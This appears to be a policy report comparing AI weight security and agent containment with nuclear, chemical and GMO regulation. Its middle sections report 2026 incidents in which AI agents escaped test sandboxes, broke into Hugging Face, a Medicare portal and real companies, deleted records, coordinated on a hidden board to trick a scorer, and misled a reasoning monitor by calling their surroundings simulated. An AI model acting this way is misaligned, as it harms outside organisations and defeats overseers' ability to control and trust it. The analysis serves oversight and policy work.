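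| Detect | Alarms, cameras and patrols | Logs of access and of outgoing data |
| Delay | Fences, locks and vaults | Encryption, approval by two people, data caps |
| Respond | Guards and police, who may recover the material | Cutting connections before the copy is complete |
| Count the stock | Weighing it and comparing with the records | Finds nothing missing |

Classification works differently for model weights than for hazardous chemicals. A chemical site can get out of CFATS-style rules by holding less, because the danger depends on the quantity. A developer that deletes nine of its ten copies of a model's weights has fewer places to guard, which is worth doing, but the remaining copy is as dangerous as all ten were. A model's classification can also become outdated even if its weights don't change, because outsiders keep finding ways to get more capability from existing models.

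RAND, an American research organisation, made the best-known attempt to define the adversary in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It described five security levels, each able to stop a stronger attacker:

1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies
5. those agencies' highest-priority operations

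RAND judged that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and expected them to need help from national security agencies to do so. RAND's security levels resemble design basis threats, except that no regulator assigns one to a developer.

Developers have adopted this approach in different ways. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework cites RAND's levels and recommends roughly the second for a model that gives substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic instead wrote its own list of attackers. Version 2.2 of its policy, which METR excerpts, aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The list included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programmes that develop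 new methods of attack.

That last exclusion matters because a state that wants a frontier model has good reason to spend money on a new method of attack, since the theft could save it the cost of training one. The NRC does not let a plutonium plant plan only for attackers who use familiar methods. Anthropic was at least open about what its standard covered, and it has since replaced that version of the policy. Outsiders have less to check or criticise when a developer promises "appropriate" security without naming any attacker.

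Laws that rely on frontier safety frameworks leave most of this choice to developers. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to name the attackers their security should stop, which must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. This roughly amounts to a minimum adversary, though a much weaker one than the NRC's.

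Inspection is also weaker. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans to audit its security programme, with independent validation of the threat model and sampling to check whether controls worked. The findings went to Anthropic's management, whereas a CFATS inspector worked for the government, could enter the site and could start a process that ended in closure. An audit whose findings stay inside a company can improve security, but it gives customers and courts little reason to believe that the security is good.

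Like chemical companies, an AI developer can check applicants' references and criminal records but cannot search intelligence files for ties to a foreign service. A government would have to search those files, as CISA did for chemical companies, but for far fewer than 500,000 people. Developers can rely less on vetting by requiring two people to approve access to weights, so that one disloyal employee cannot get access alone. AI agents working inside the developer's systems are another kind of insider, and background checks do not apply to them.

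### Buying time with a data cap

A file the size of Kimi K3 takes about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A developer can increase that time by capping how fast data may leave the systems that store the weights. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary office connection speed, one terabyte takes about 22 hours to leave. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. The last column of the table is for a file the size of Kimi K3.

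| Cap on all outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 259 days |

The extra time helps only if someone checks outgoing traffic. A 22-hour copy that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday finishes by 4 p.m. on Saturday, when the security team may be at home. If the copy takes 93 days, a team that reviews outgoing traffic every week has 13 chances to notice it. If each review independently had a one-in-five chance of spotting the leak, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.8^13, or about 5%.

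The reviews may not be independent, though. Any blind spot in the monitoring tool will probably be there every week, in which case the 13th review adds little to the first. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommend that AI developers use defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection with no reliance on any one alone. Their example is an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth prevented a detonation. Two of the mechanisms failed from a single cause, so the bomb had fewer than four independent protections. Similarly, a data cap and an alarm are not independent layers of protection if one administrator can switch off both.

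A cap also has to leave room for the business. At about six bytes per word, 1 megabit per second carries around 20,000 words of text per second. That is plenty for a few researchers, but a popular hosted model needs more. Imagine a service that sends 100 million answers a day of 300 words each. Its answers add up to

100 million × 300 words × 6 bytes = 180 billion bytes per day,

or about 17 megabits per second. A terabyte is then about five and a half days' worth of answers. Even a service of that size could therefore set a cap that slows a thief down by days, if it handles only text. Images and video would raise the cap a lot. The developer can do better by separating the machines, with a very low cap where it stores spare copies and a higher one where it answers customers.

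This calculation holds only if the cap applies to the combined traffic on every route out of the system. A limit of 1 megabit per second on each of a hundred connections allows 100 megabits per second in total. The cap also does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so data centres still need the locks, searches and escorts that chemical plants use. Storing the model in fewer bits per number shortens the delay, because the file is smaller.

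Anthropic has adopted this approach. When it put its third-level security standard into force in May 2025, it said it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights and requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot work out whether it would delay a theft by hours or months.

A security team has to respond before the last part of the file leaves. Half a stolen model is probably of little use, so a team that cuts the connection on day 60 of a 93-day transfer has mostly succeeded. A team that notices on day 94 can change passwords and call the police, and some AI laws require it to report certain thefts, but none of this retrieves the copy. Police who recover a stolen drum of chemicals know that the thief no longer has it, but if they seize a computer with stolen weights on it, they can't tell how many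 other copies exist.

### Why a stock count finds nothing missing

Plants that handle nuclear material keep accounts of it, much as a bank does of money. At the end of each period, the plant measures what it has and compares the result with its books:

inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 35. Its books show 105 kilograms, but the material on hand weighs 104.2. The missing 0.8 kilograms might be stuck in the pipes, might be a measurement error, or might have been stolen, so the plant has to investigate. This kind of accounting is slow and imprecise, but it can reveal a theft that the guards and cameras missed, and it gives investigators an idea of how much is gone.

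Nuclear facilities can detect a past theft by comparing the material on hand with their records. This last check does not work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. If the alarms miss the theft while it happens, the developer may first learn of it when the model turns up somewhere else.

The closest substitute for counting objects is to count events. A developer can record every authorised copy of the weights and every time a person or program reads them, then look for reads that no task explains. The record will not include access by routes the developer does not monitor. It should be stored where the people who use the weights can't edit it. Counting objects is similarly unreliable for pathogens, so select agent laboratories rely heavily on controlling who enters the room.

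Tracing a stolen copy is also difficult. Nuclear material contains isotopes and impurities that can help a laboratory work out where it was made. Copies of a model file are identical, so nothing in a recovered copy shows when it left or whose access the thief used. A developer could give each authorised holder a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy would point to one holder. But further training might blur the difference, and investigators would first have to obtain the copy. The model's answers might reveal which model it is, but a thief who uses it privately need not show them to anyone.

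### What intruders have taken so far

Few break-ins at AI companies are publicly known, and most involved something other than model weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had gained access to an internal discussion forum at OpenAI in early 2023. The intruder took details of the company's technology from employees' conversations but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

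The most recent case involves Fireworks, a California company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, a criminal group took account and billing information and secrets, the credentials that let people and programs into a system. In the second, on October 23 and 24, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. From there they reached the company's development machines and ran their own program on them. They accessed internal data, invoices, datasets and what the article calls "other AI-related data".

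Fireworks' account, as Greig gives it, does not make clear whether the last category included weights. Even if it did, the loss might be small, because Fireworks serves open-weight models that anyone can download. Losing privately fine-tuned versions would be more serious. The second break-in also shows that a developer's boundary includes its suppliers. The workplace software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, disconnected its systems after it heard of the incident on November 2. Four days later, it learned that the intruders might have reached its customers' data.

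Many criminals appear to want access to a model more than the model itself. Intruders hijack a company's paid access to a large language model and often resell it, which Google's security researchers call LLMjacking. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. A thief who is after money has good reason to prefer this, because running a stolen frontier model takes expensive hardware, while stolen access includes the hardware and the victim pays for it. A state that already has data centres wouldn't need to buy that hardware, and it would have no reason to advertise a successful theft. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model.

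The best-known leak of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta had checked the applicants, but each approved researcher held a complete copy on a machine outside Meta's control.

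## AI agents that act on outside systems

An agent can harm outsiders even if nobody takes the model's weights out of the developer's systems. An agent consists of a model and software that lets the model act on a computer. A person sets a task, the model writes out a step such as opening a web page or running a command, and the software carries out the step and returns the result. The model then writes the next step, and this loop can continue for a long time with nobody watching. In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

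Containing an agent means controlling a running process, and some barriers that protect weights do little to help. A data cap of 1 megabit per second stretches the theft of a terabyte over 93 days, but an agent's actions are tiny by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack on the company that July. If an agent could trigger each one with a 2,000-byte message, sending all the messages under the same cap would take

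17,000 × 2,000 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 million bits per second = 272 seconds,

or about four and a half minutes.

Developers rely mainly on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent can run commands without reaching anything else. They also restrict the agent's network connections, limit which passwords and keys it can use, and monitor what it does. Containing an agent in a sandbox is harder than containing a chlorine spill with a dike, because an agent stuck on a task may try every connection it can find.

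### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said the agent found a way round after the portal repeatedly blocked it, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

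The agent gained unauthorised access to files, but the direct harm seems to have been small. Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregate statistics and no personal medical data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Australian officials did not notice the break-in, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates to June 19. The article reports that OpenAI had logged it by August 12. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after logging it. Staff saw the email the next day.

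OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it not public. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more.

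### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face did more damage. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which checks whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The agents that drove the attack mostly used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they got past the barriers and reached Hugging Face's systems.

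Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

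OpenAI let two METR staff and one Redwood Research researcher spend six days at the company examining how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the results. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had told them to carry out. The most common reason for the attack in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

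Impossible tasks probably contributed a lot to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the answers through cheating. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

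Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and fixed the flaw it had found. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

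Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and cut off access on July 13, according to Dubach's account of the company's forensic timeline. It told law enforcement, and on July 16 it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, though it did not know at the time which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

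OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack while investigating a July 19 alarm, which went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

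OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely link on July 20. Until then, Hugging Face could repair its own systems but had nobody it could ask to switch off the agents. It tried to analyse the attack with other developers' commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the agents because it still held the weights. By July 23 it had shut down the uses of this model family that it knew of and locked away the weights. It found and shut down one more version on July 29. If the agents had been running on copies of an open-weight model, no developer could have done this.

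### Anthropic, Google and a British government test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them had ended in break-ins at three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, 2026, describes the incidents.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that it deleted records.
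- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into a company's online application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic began its review on July 23, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

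The review had also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious.

| Break-in in 2026 | Developer | Outside systems | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Third parties' systems | Anthropic, in August | About seven months |
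| April onwards | Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic, on July 24 | Up to about three months |
| June 19 | OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| July 11 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by July 13 | About two days |

In May, Google's Gemini model similarly got into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity testing, according to bzh.life. Anthropic's break-in happened earlier, in January, although the site describes Google's as the first known case of its kind.

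On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those incidents include more than attacks on outsiders.

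### Why the safeguards were off

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's review all happened during developers' own tests, in which the agents ran without the classifiers that protect public versions of the models. This was sensible, because a classifier that blocks hacking would stop testers from finding out how well a model can hack. But it meant that safety depended almost entirely on isolating the agents. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

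Frontier safety frameworks can fail to cover models during development. OpenAI's, for example, requires safeguards at that stage only for models rated "Critical". A check before deployment would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to deploy it.

The missing safeguards would probably have helped. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three break-ins it reported in July. Both developers ran these tests themselves, after the incidents. Leaving every safeguard on during tests is not an easy fix, because the results would then reflect the safeguards as well as the model.

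### Pauses and new barriers

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. On August 26, OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Some other research was slowly resuming. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for the tests.

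Both companies strengthened isolation. OpenAI now runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Organisations that test Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards must cut off the internet by default, check the isolation before every test and confirm that the task is solvable. They must also tell the model plainly what it may not touch, because Anthropic had previously claimed only that there was no internet access.

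OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

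Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on past incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Newer models behaved better but still needed barriers. In a simulated version of the break-in, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

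Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The investigation by METR and Redwood did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents.

### Configuration errors or unreliable isolation

Anthropic's July report described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. It then got into the organisations' systems by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. Careful checks before the tests could have prevented all of it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the remedies for the Hugging Face attack are old ones, such as isolating code and protecting credentials,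 and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as a configuration error. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another within days. The British test is also a counterexample, because the testers had opened the connection on purpose and the model still did things it had no permission to do.

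Anthropic also changed its assessment in September, concluding that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had previously stopped by itself kept attacking in most reruns.

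Configuration errors therefore explain how Anthropic's agents got online, but not why they attacked once they were there. Such errors are also hard to eliminate when a developer runs so many tests. Six of the 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43, though this estimate is rough because four of the six runs were attempts at the same test. A weaker model with the same open connection would probably have done little harm, so configuration errors that developers could once tolerate have become dangerous.

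The worst-case rule for chlorine tanks avoids this dispute by requiring the operator to assume that the tank fails, whatever the cause. A developer could plan for agents the same way, by assuming that the sandbox fails and working out what an agent could do before someone stops it. Under OpenAI's new targets, stopping it could take an hour after a monitor detects a problem, about as long as Mythos 5's package was online.

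## Contained use and deliberate release in the law on genetically modified organisms

Anyone who gets hold of an escaped AI model can copy it, so a developer planning for a failed sandbox can't assume that a small escape will do only limited harm. European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) has dealt with a similar problem since 1990. A GMO is a living thing whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that doesn't happen through mating or natural recombination. GMOs can reproduce, cross borders and mix with their unmodified relatives, and the effects may be irreversible.

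The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers contained use, meaning work with genetically modified micro-organisms behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The EU's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) covers deliberate release, meaning intentionally introducing a genetically modified organism into the environment without such barriers. The legal duties therefore change when someone removes the barriers. Similarly, an AI developer gives up most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights.

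### Four classes of contained use

Before starting work, a laboratory must assess what could go wrong and put the work in one of four classes. Each class has its own level of containment, with a minimum set of required equipment.

| Class | Risk | Examples of what the laboratory needs | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Easily cleaned benches, protective clothing | Notify the authority of the premises once |
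| 2 | Low | Restricted access, biohazard signs | Notify the authority, and normally wait 45 days the first time |
| 3 | Moderate | Separate laboratory, filtered exhaust air | Get written consent, which can take up to 90 days |
| 4 | High | Airlock, shower, complete change of clothes, air filtered in both directions | Get written consent, which can take up to 90 days |

If the class is in doubt, the laboratory must use the stricter measures unless the authority agrees there is enough evidence for weaker ones. The class depends on the activity as well as the organism. Injecting a microbe into animals, or handling it with equipment that sprays fine droplets, may require a higher class than growing it in a flask.

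If a containment failure could seriously endanger people or the environment outside, the authority must ensure that an emergency plan exists before work begins. It must also ensure that organisations that an accident could affect receive information about the plan without having to ask. After an accident, the laboratory must immediately tell the authority what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantity, and how it has responded. The European Commission keeps a register of accidents and their causes.

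### From field trial to market

Under the 2001 directive, deliberate release follows the "step by step" principle. A company gradually reduces containment and increases the scale of release, taking each new step only if its evaluation of the earlier ones shows that it can. A modified crop must undergo satisfactory field testing in the kinds of ecosystem it could affect before it can be considered for sale.

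A company that wants to run a field trial sends a dossier to the authority of the country where the trial will take place. The dossier contains an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan, and plans for clean-up and emergencies. The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for more information, and the trial can't start without its written consent. After the trial, the company reports any effects on health or the environment. If new information about the risks emerges, the authority can make the company change, suspend or end the trial.

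Selling the crop requires a second consent. One national authority has 90 days to assess the application. If the authority is in favour, the other member states and the Commission have 60 days to object, so an undisputed application can take 150 days. If a dispute persists, the decision goes to an EU-level procedure.

The market consent lasts at most ten years. It sets the conditions of use, which may include where farmers can grow the crop, and requires the company to monitor the crop and report what it finds. To renew the consent, the company must apply at least nine months before the consent expires and include the monitoring results. The company must submit a new application for any new use. If new evidence gives a member state detailed grounds to think the crop is dangerous, the state can provisionally ban the crop on its own territory, and in severe cases it must take emergency measures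 such as stopping sales.

In 2003, a separate regulation replaced the directive's general duty to make products traceable. Each firm in the supply chain must now tell the next one in writing that a product contains GMOs, and must keep records of its suppliers and business customers for five years. Member states also keep registers of where people grow GMOs.

Under the directive, giving a GMO away counts as placing it on the market, just as selling it does. A company therefore can't avoid the second consent by offering its seeds for free.

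### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The EU has now relaxed some of these rules for plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), which are modern methods of editing a plant's genes. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in December 2025, and Parliament adopted it on June 17, 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic* explains that the law creates two categories. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified that a plant qualifies, the law treats it much like an ordinary plant, although its seed bags must have a label. Plants with larger or more complex changes fall into NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

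The new rules start to apply two years after they enter into force, so the old ones remain in use until at least mid-2028. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify for NGT-1, however small the genetic change.

A separate proposal would remove the time limit on some market consents, apparently for modified micro-organisms, according to a consultation paper by the scientific society Applied Microbiology International. Companies must currently submit updated information and monitoring results to renew a consent, and removing the time limit would remove that occasion for review.

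The new plant law classifies plants by their final characteristics rather than by how they were made. Rules for AI involve a similar choice. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing, which is a rule based on how the model was made. Frontier safety frameworks instead use tests of what the finished model can do. Such tests measure the danger more directly, but a computing threshold is easier to check and harder for a model to evade by hiding its abilities.

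### StarLink maize

The two best-documented failures of limited permission happened in the United States, where three agencies share oversight of modified crops. The first involved StarLink, a maize that produces an insect-killing protein called Cry9C. The protein breaks down slowly in digestive fluids, as some food allergens do. Because EPA could not rule out allergic reactions, it approved StarLink in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use only. The developer, Aventis, was responsible for keeping it out of human food.

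The attempt to keep StarLink separate lasted about two years. In September 2000, a laboratory chosen by the campaign group Friends of the Earth found StarLink in taco shells, as Just Food reported. Manufacturers recalled nearly 300 products, and Aventis stopped selling the seed and gave up its registration. One estimate in CBS News' *The Starlink Nightmare* put the cost to American agriculture at $1 billion.

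Farmers planted StarLink on only 0.43% of the country's maize acreage in 2000. Yet about 9.5% of grain tests were positive in April and August 2001, according to EPA's *Draft White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein* (2007). The difference is probably due to mixing, since grain from many farms goes into the same silos and lorries. The test strips could detect about one StarLink kernel in 800, so a small amount could make a large shipment test positive.

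Removal worked well, but slowly. More than 400 facilities ran over 4 million tests on 4 billion bushels and sent contaminated grain to animal feed or industrial use. In the year to September 2006, about 0.01% of tests were positive. This share had fallen 950-fold since 2001, an average fall of about three-quarters a year. EPA (2008) concluded that more testing would not protect health any further, and in April 2008 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its advice to test, more than seven years after the discovery.

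Even then, some of the protein may have remained. In a 2005 survey, a more sensitive laboratory test was positive for about 11% of more than 1,100 samples that had all passed the strip test. The amounts were tiny, and some of the positives may have come from other proteins that react in the same way. By 2007, nobody had reliably linked an allergic reaction to StarLink.

### LLRICE 601

The second failure began with field trials of LLRICE 601, a rice that tolerates one of Aventis's herbicides. Aventis ran the trials in Puerto Rico and four southern states from 1998 to 2001 and never applied to sell the rice. Bayer bought Aventis's crop business as the trials were ending.

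In January 2006, the rice cooperative Riceland Foods found traces of modified DNA in the 2005 harvest. Endres and Gardner (2006), in *Genetically Engineered Rice*, write that Riceland first suspected that the DNA came from stray maize or soya. Riceland took more samples in May and told Bayer in June. The US Department of Agriculture announced the discovery in August, about five years after the last trial.

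Japan banned American long-grain rice, and the EU began testing every shipment. Rice futures fell by nearly 14% (Endres and Johnson, 2011, *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*), but the price recovered by the end of September 2006. Bayer eventually agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers.

LLRICE 601 reached the foundation seed of a commercial variety called Cheniere, but nobody has established how. The route was still unclear when Bayer settled, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Birds, floods or plants left over from a trial could have carried it there, or someone may have mixed up seeds.

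The industry tried to remove LLRICE 601 by recommending that nobody sell Cheniere seed in 2007 and that buyers test deliveries at random. Meanwhile, the Department of Agriculture approved the rice as safe because it closely resembled two varieties that had already passed review. The approval made any remaining traces lawful in the United States.

Outsiders, rather than the developers or regulators, first found StarLink and LLRICE 601, because they tested products they had reason to care about. Testing also made both removals easier to manage. Once a test for LLRICE 601 existed, importers could replace blanket bans on American rice with checks on each shipment. Endres and Gardner therefore suggest that developers submit a detection test for every variety they grow in field trials, including those they don't plan to sell.

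Before letting outsiders use a model, an AI developer could similarly give a regulator a method for recognising that model from its answers, though this method would not detect copies that people use in private.

### The equivalent steps for an AI model

The stages of a GMO's release roughly match four ways of using an AI model. The last column covers California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

| GMO stage | Closest AI stage | Legal conditions for the AI stage |
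|---|---|---|
| Contained use | Internal use | Some planning and reporting duties |
| Field trial | Access for vetted partners | Mostly the same as for general access |
| Sale under a market consent | General access to a hosted model | Risk assessment, safeguards and documentation |
| Sale or free supply under a market consent | Open weights | Broadly the same as for a hosted model |

A GMO developer needs an authority's written consent for the two riskiest classes of contained use, and separate consent to run a field trial and to put the product on the market. SB 53 and the AI Act don't require the developer of a general-purpose model to get an authority's consent for any of the equivalent steps.

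Internal use has the fewest legal conditions. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the AI Act's computing threshold, which can happen before release. Most of the Act's other duties for such models apply only once the provider places them on the market.

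The law on contained use is a useful model for this stage because it applies whether or not the laboratory plans to release the organism. A rule like Directive 2009/41/EC would have required an assessment before OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, even though the company never planned to release the main model involved.

Such a rule could also classify what a developer does with a model, whereas frontier safety frameworks mostly classify the model itself. Summarising documents with a frontier model might be class 1. Testing the same model's hacking ability with its classifiers switched off might be class 3 or 4 and require independent layers of isolation, staff on call and a plan for warning outsiders. The developer would have to review the class immediately if containment proved inadequate. An authority that learned of a serious problem could suspend the tests itself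 instead of leaving the decision to the developer's on-call staff.

Developers start new tests constantly, so a 90-day wait before each one would delay all their work, including safety research. The directive partly avoids this problem by letting class 1 work continue without further notification and by shortening the wait for consent to 45 days at premises that already have consent for the same class or a higher one. Under an AI version, regulators would probably have to approve a testing facility and a type of test instead of each run.

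### Access for vetted partners

Developers have introduced something like a field trial without a law requiring it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

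Vetted access can give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities, and it can give the developer evidence about whether wider access would be safe. Only the second purpose matches the step-by-step principle, and it requires enough time between steps to learn something. OpenAI started releasing Astra to selected organisations on September 3 and said that paying ChatGPT users would get access over the following days. That gap is too short to learn much from the first group, though OpenAI had also tested the model beforehand.

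A developer can also keep a model's most dangerous abilities at the restricted stage indefinitely while releasing the rest. StarLink maize was similarly approved for some uses and not others. That restriction failed because every farmer, haulier and silo operator had to keep the grain separate, and StarLink kernels look like other yellow maize. A hosted model is easier to restrict because each request goes through the developer's servers, where the developer can check which account sent it.

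Restricting access to vetted partners is a much weaker safeguard if each partner receives the weights, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA showed. Meta's release was the equivalent, in GMO law, of a field trial in which every participant took home seeds that could grow anywhere.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A trial plot limits exposure physically, because the crop covers a known number of hectares and someone can inspect the edges. A model's access tier limits exposure only by account, and people can steal, share or resell accounts. But a developer can close an account within seconds, while a trial crop may drop seeds that sprout the next year.

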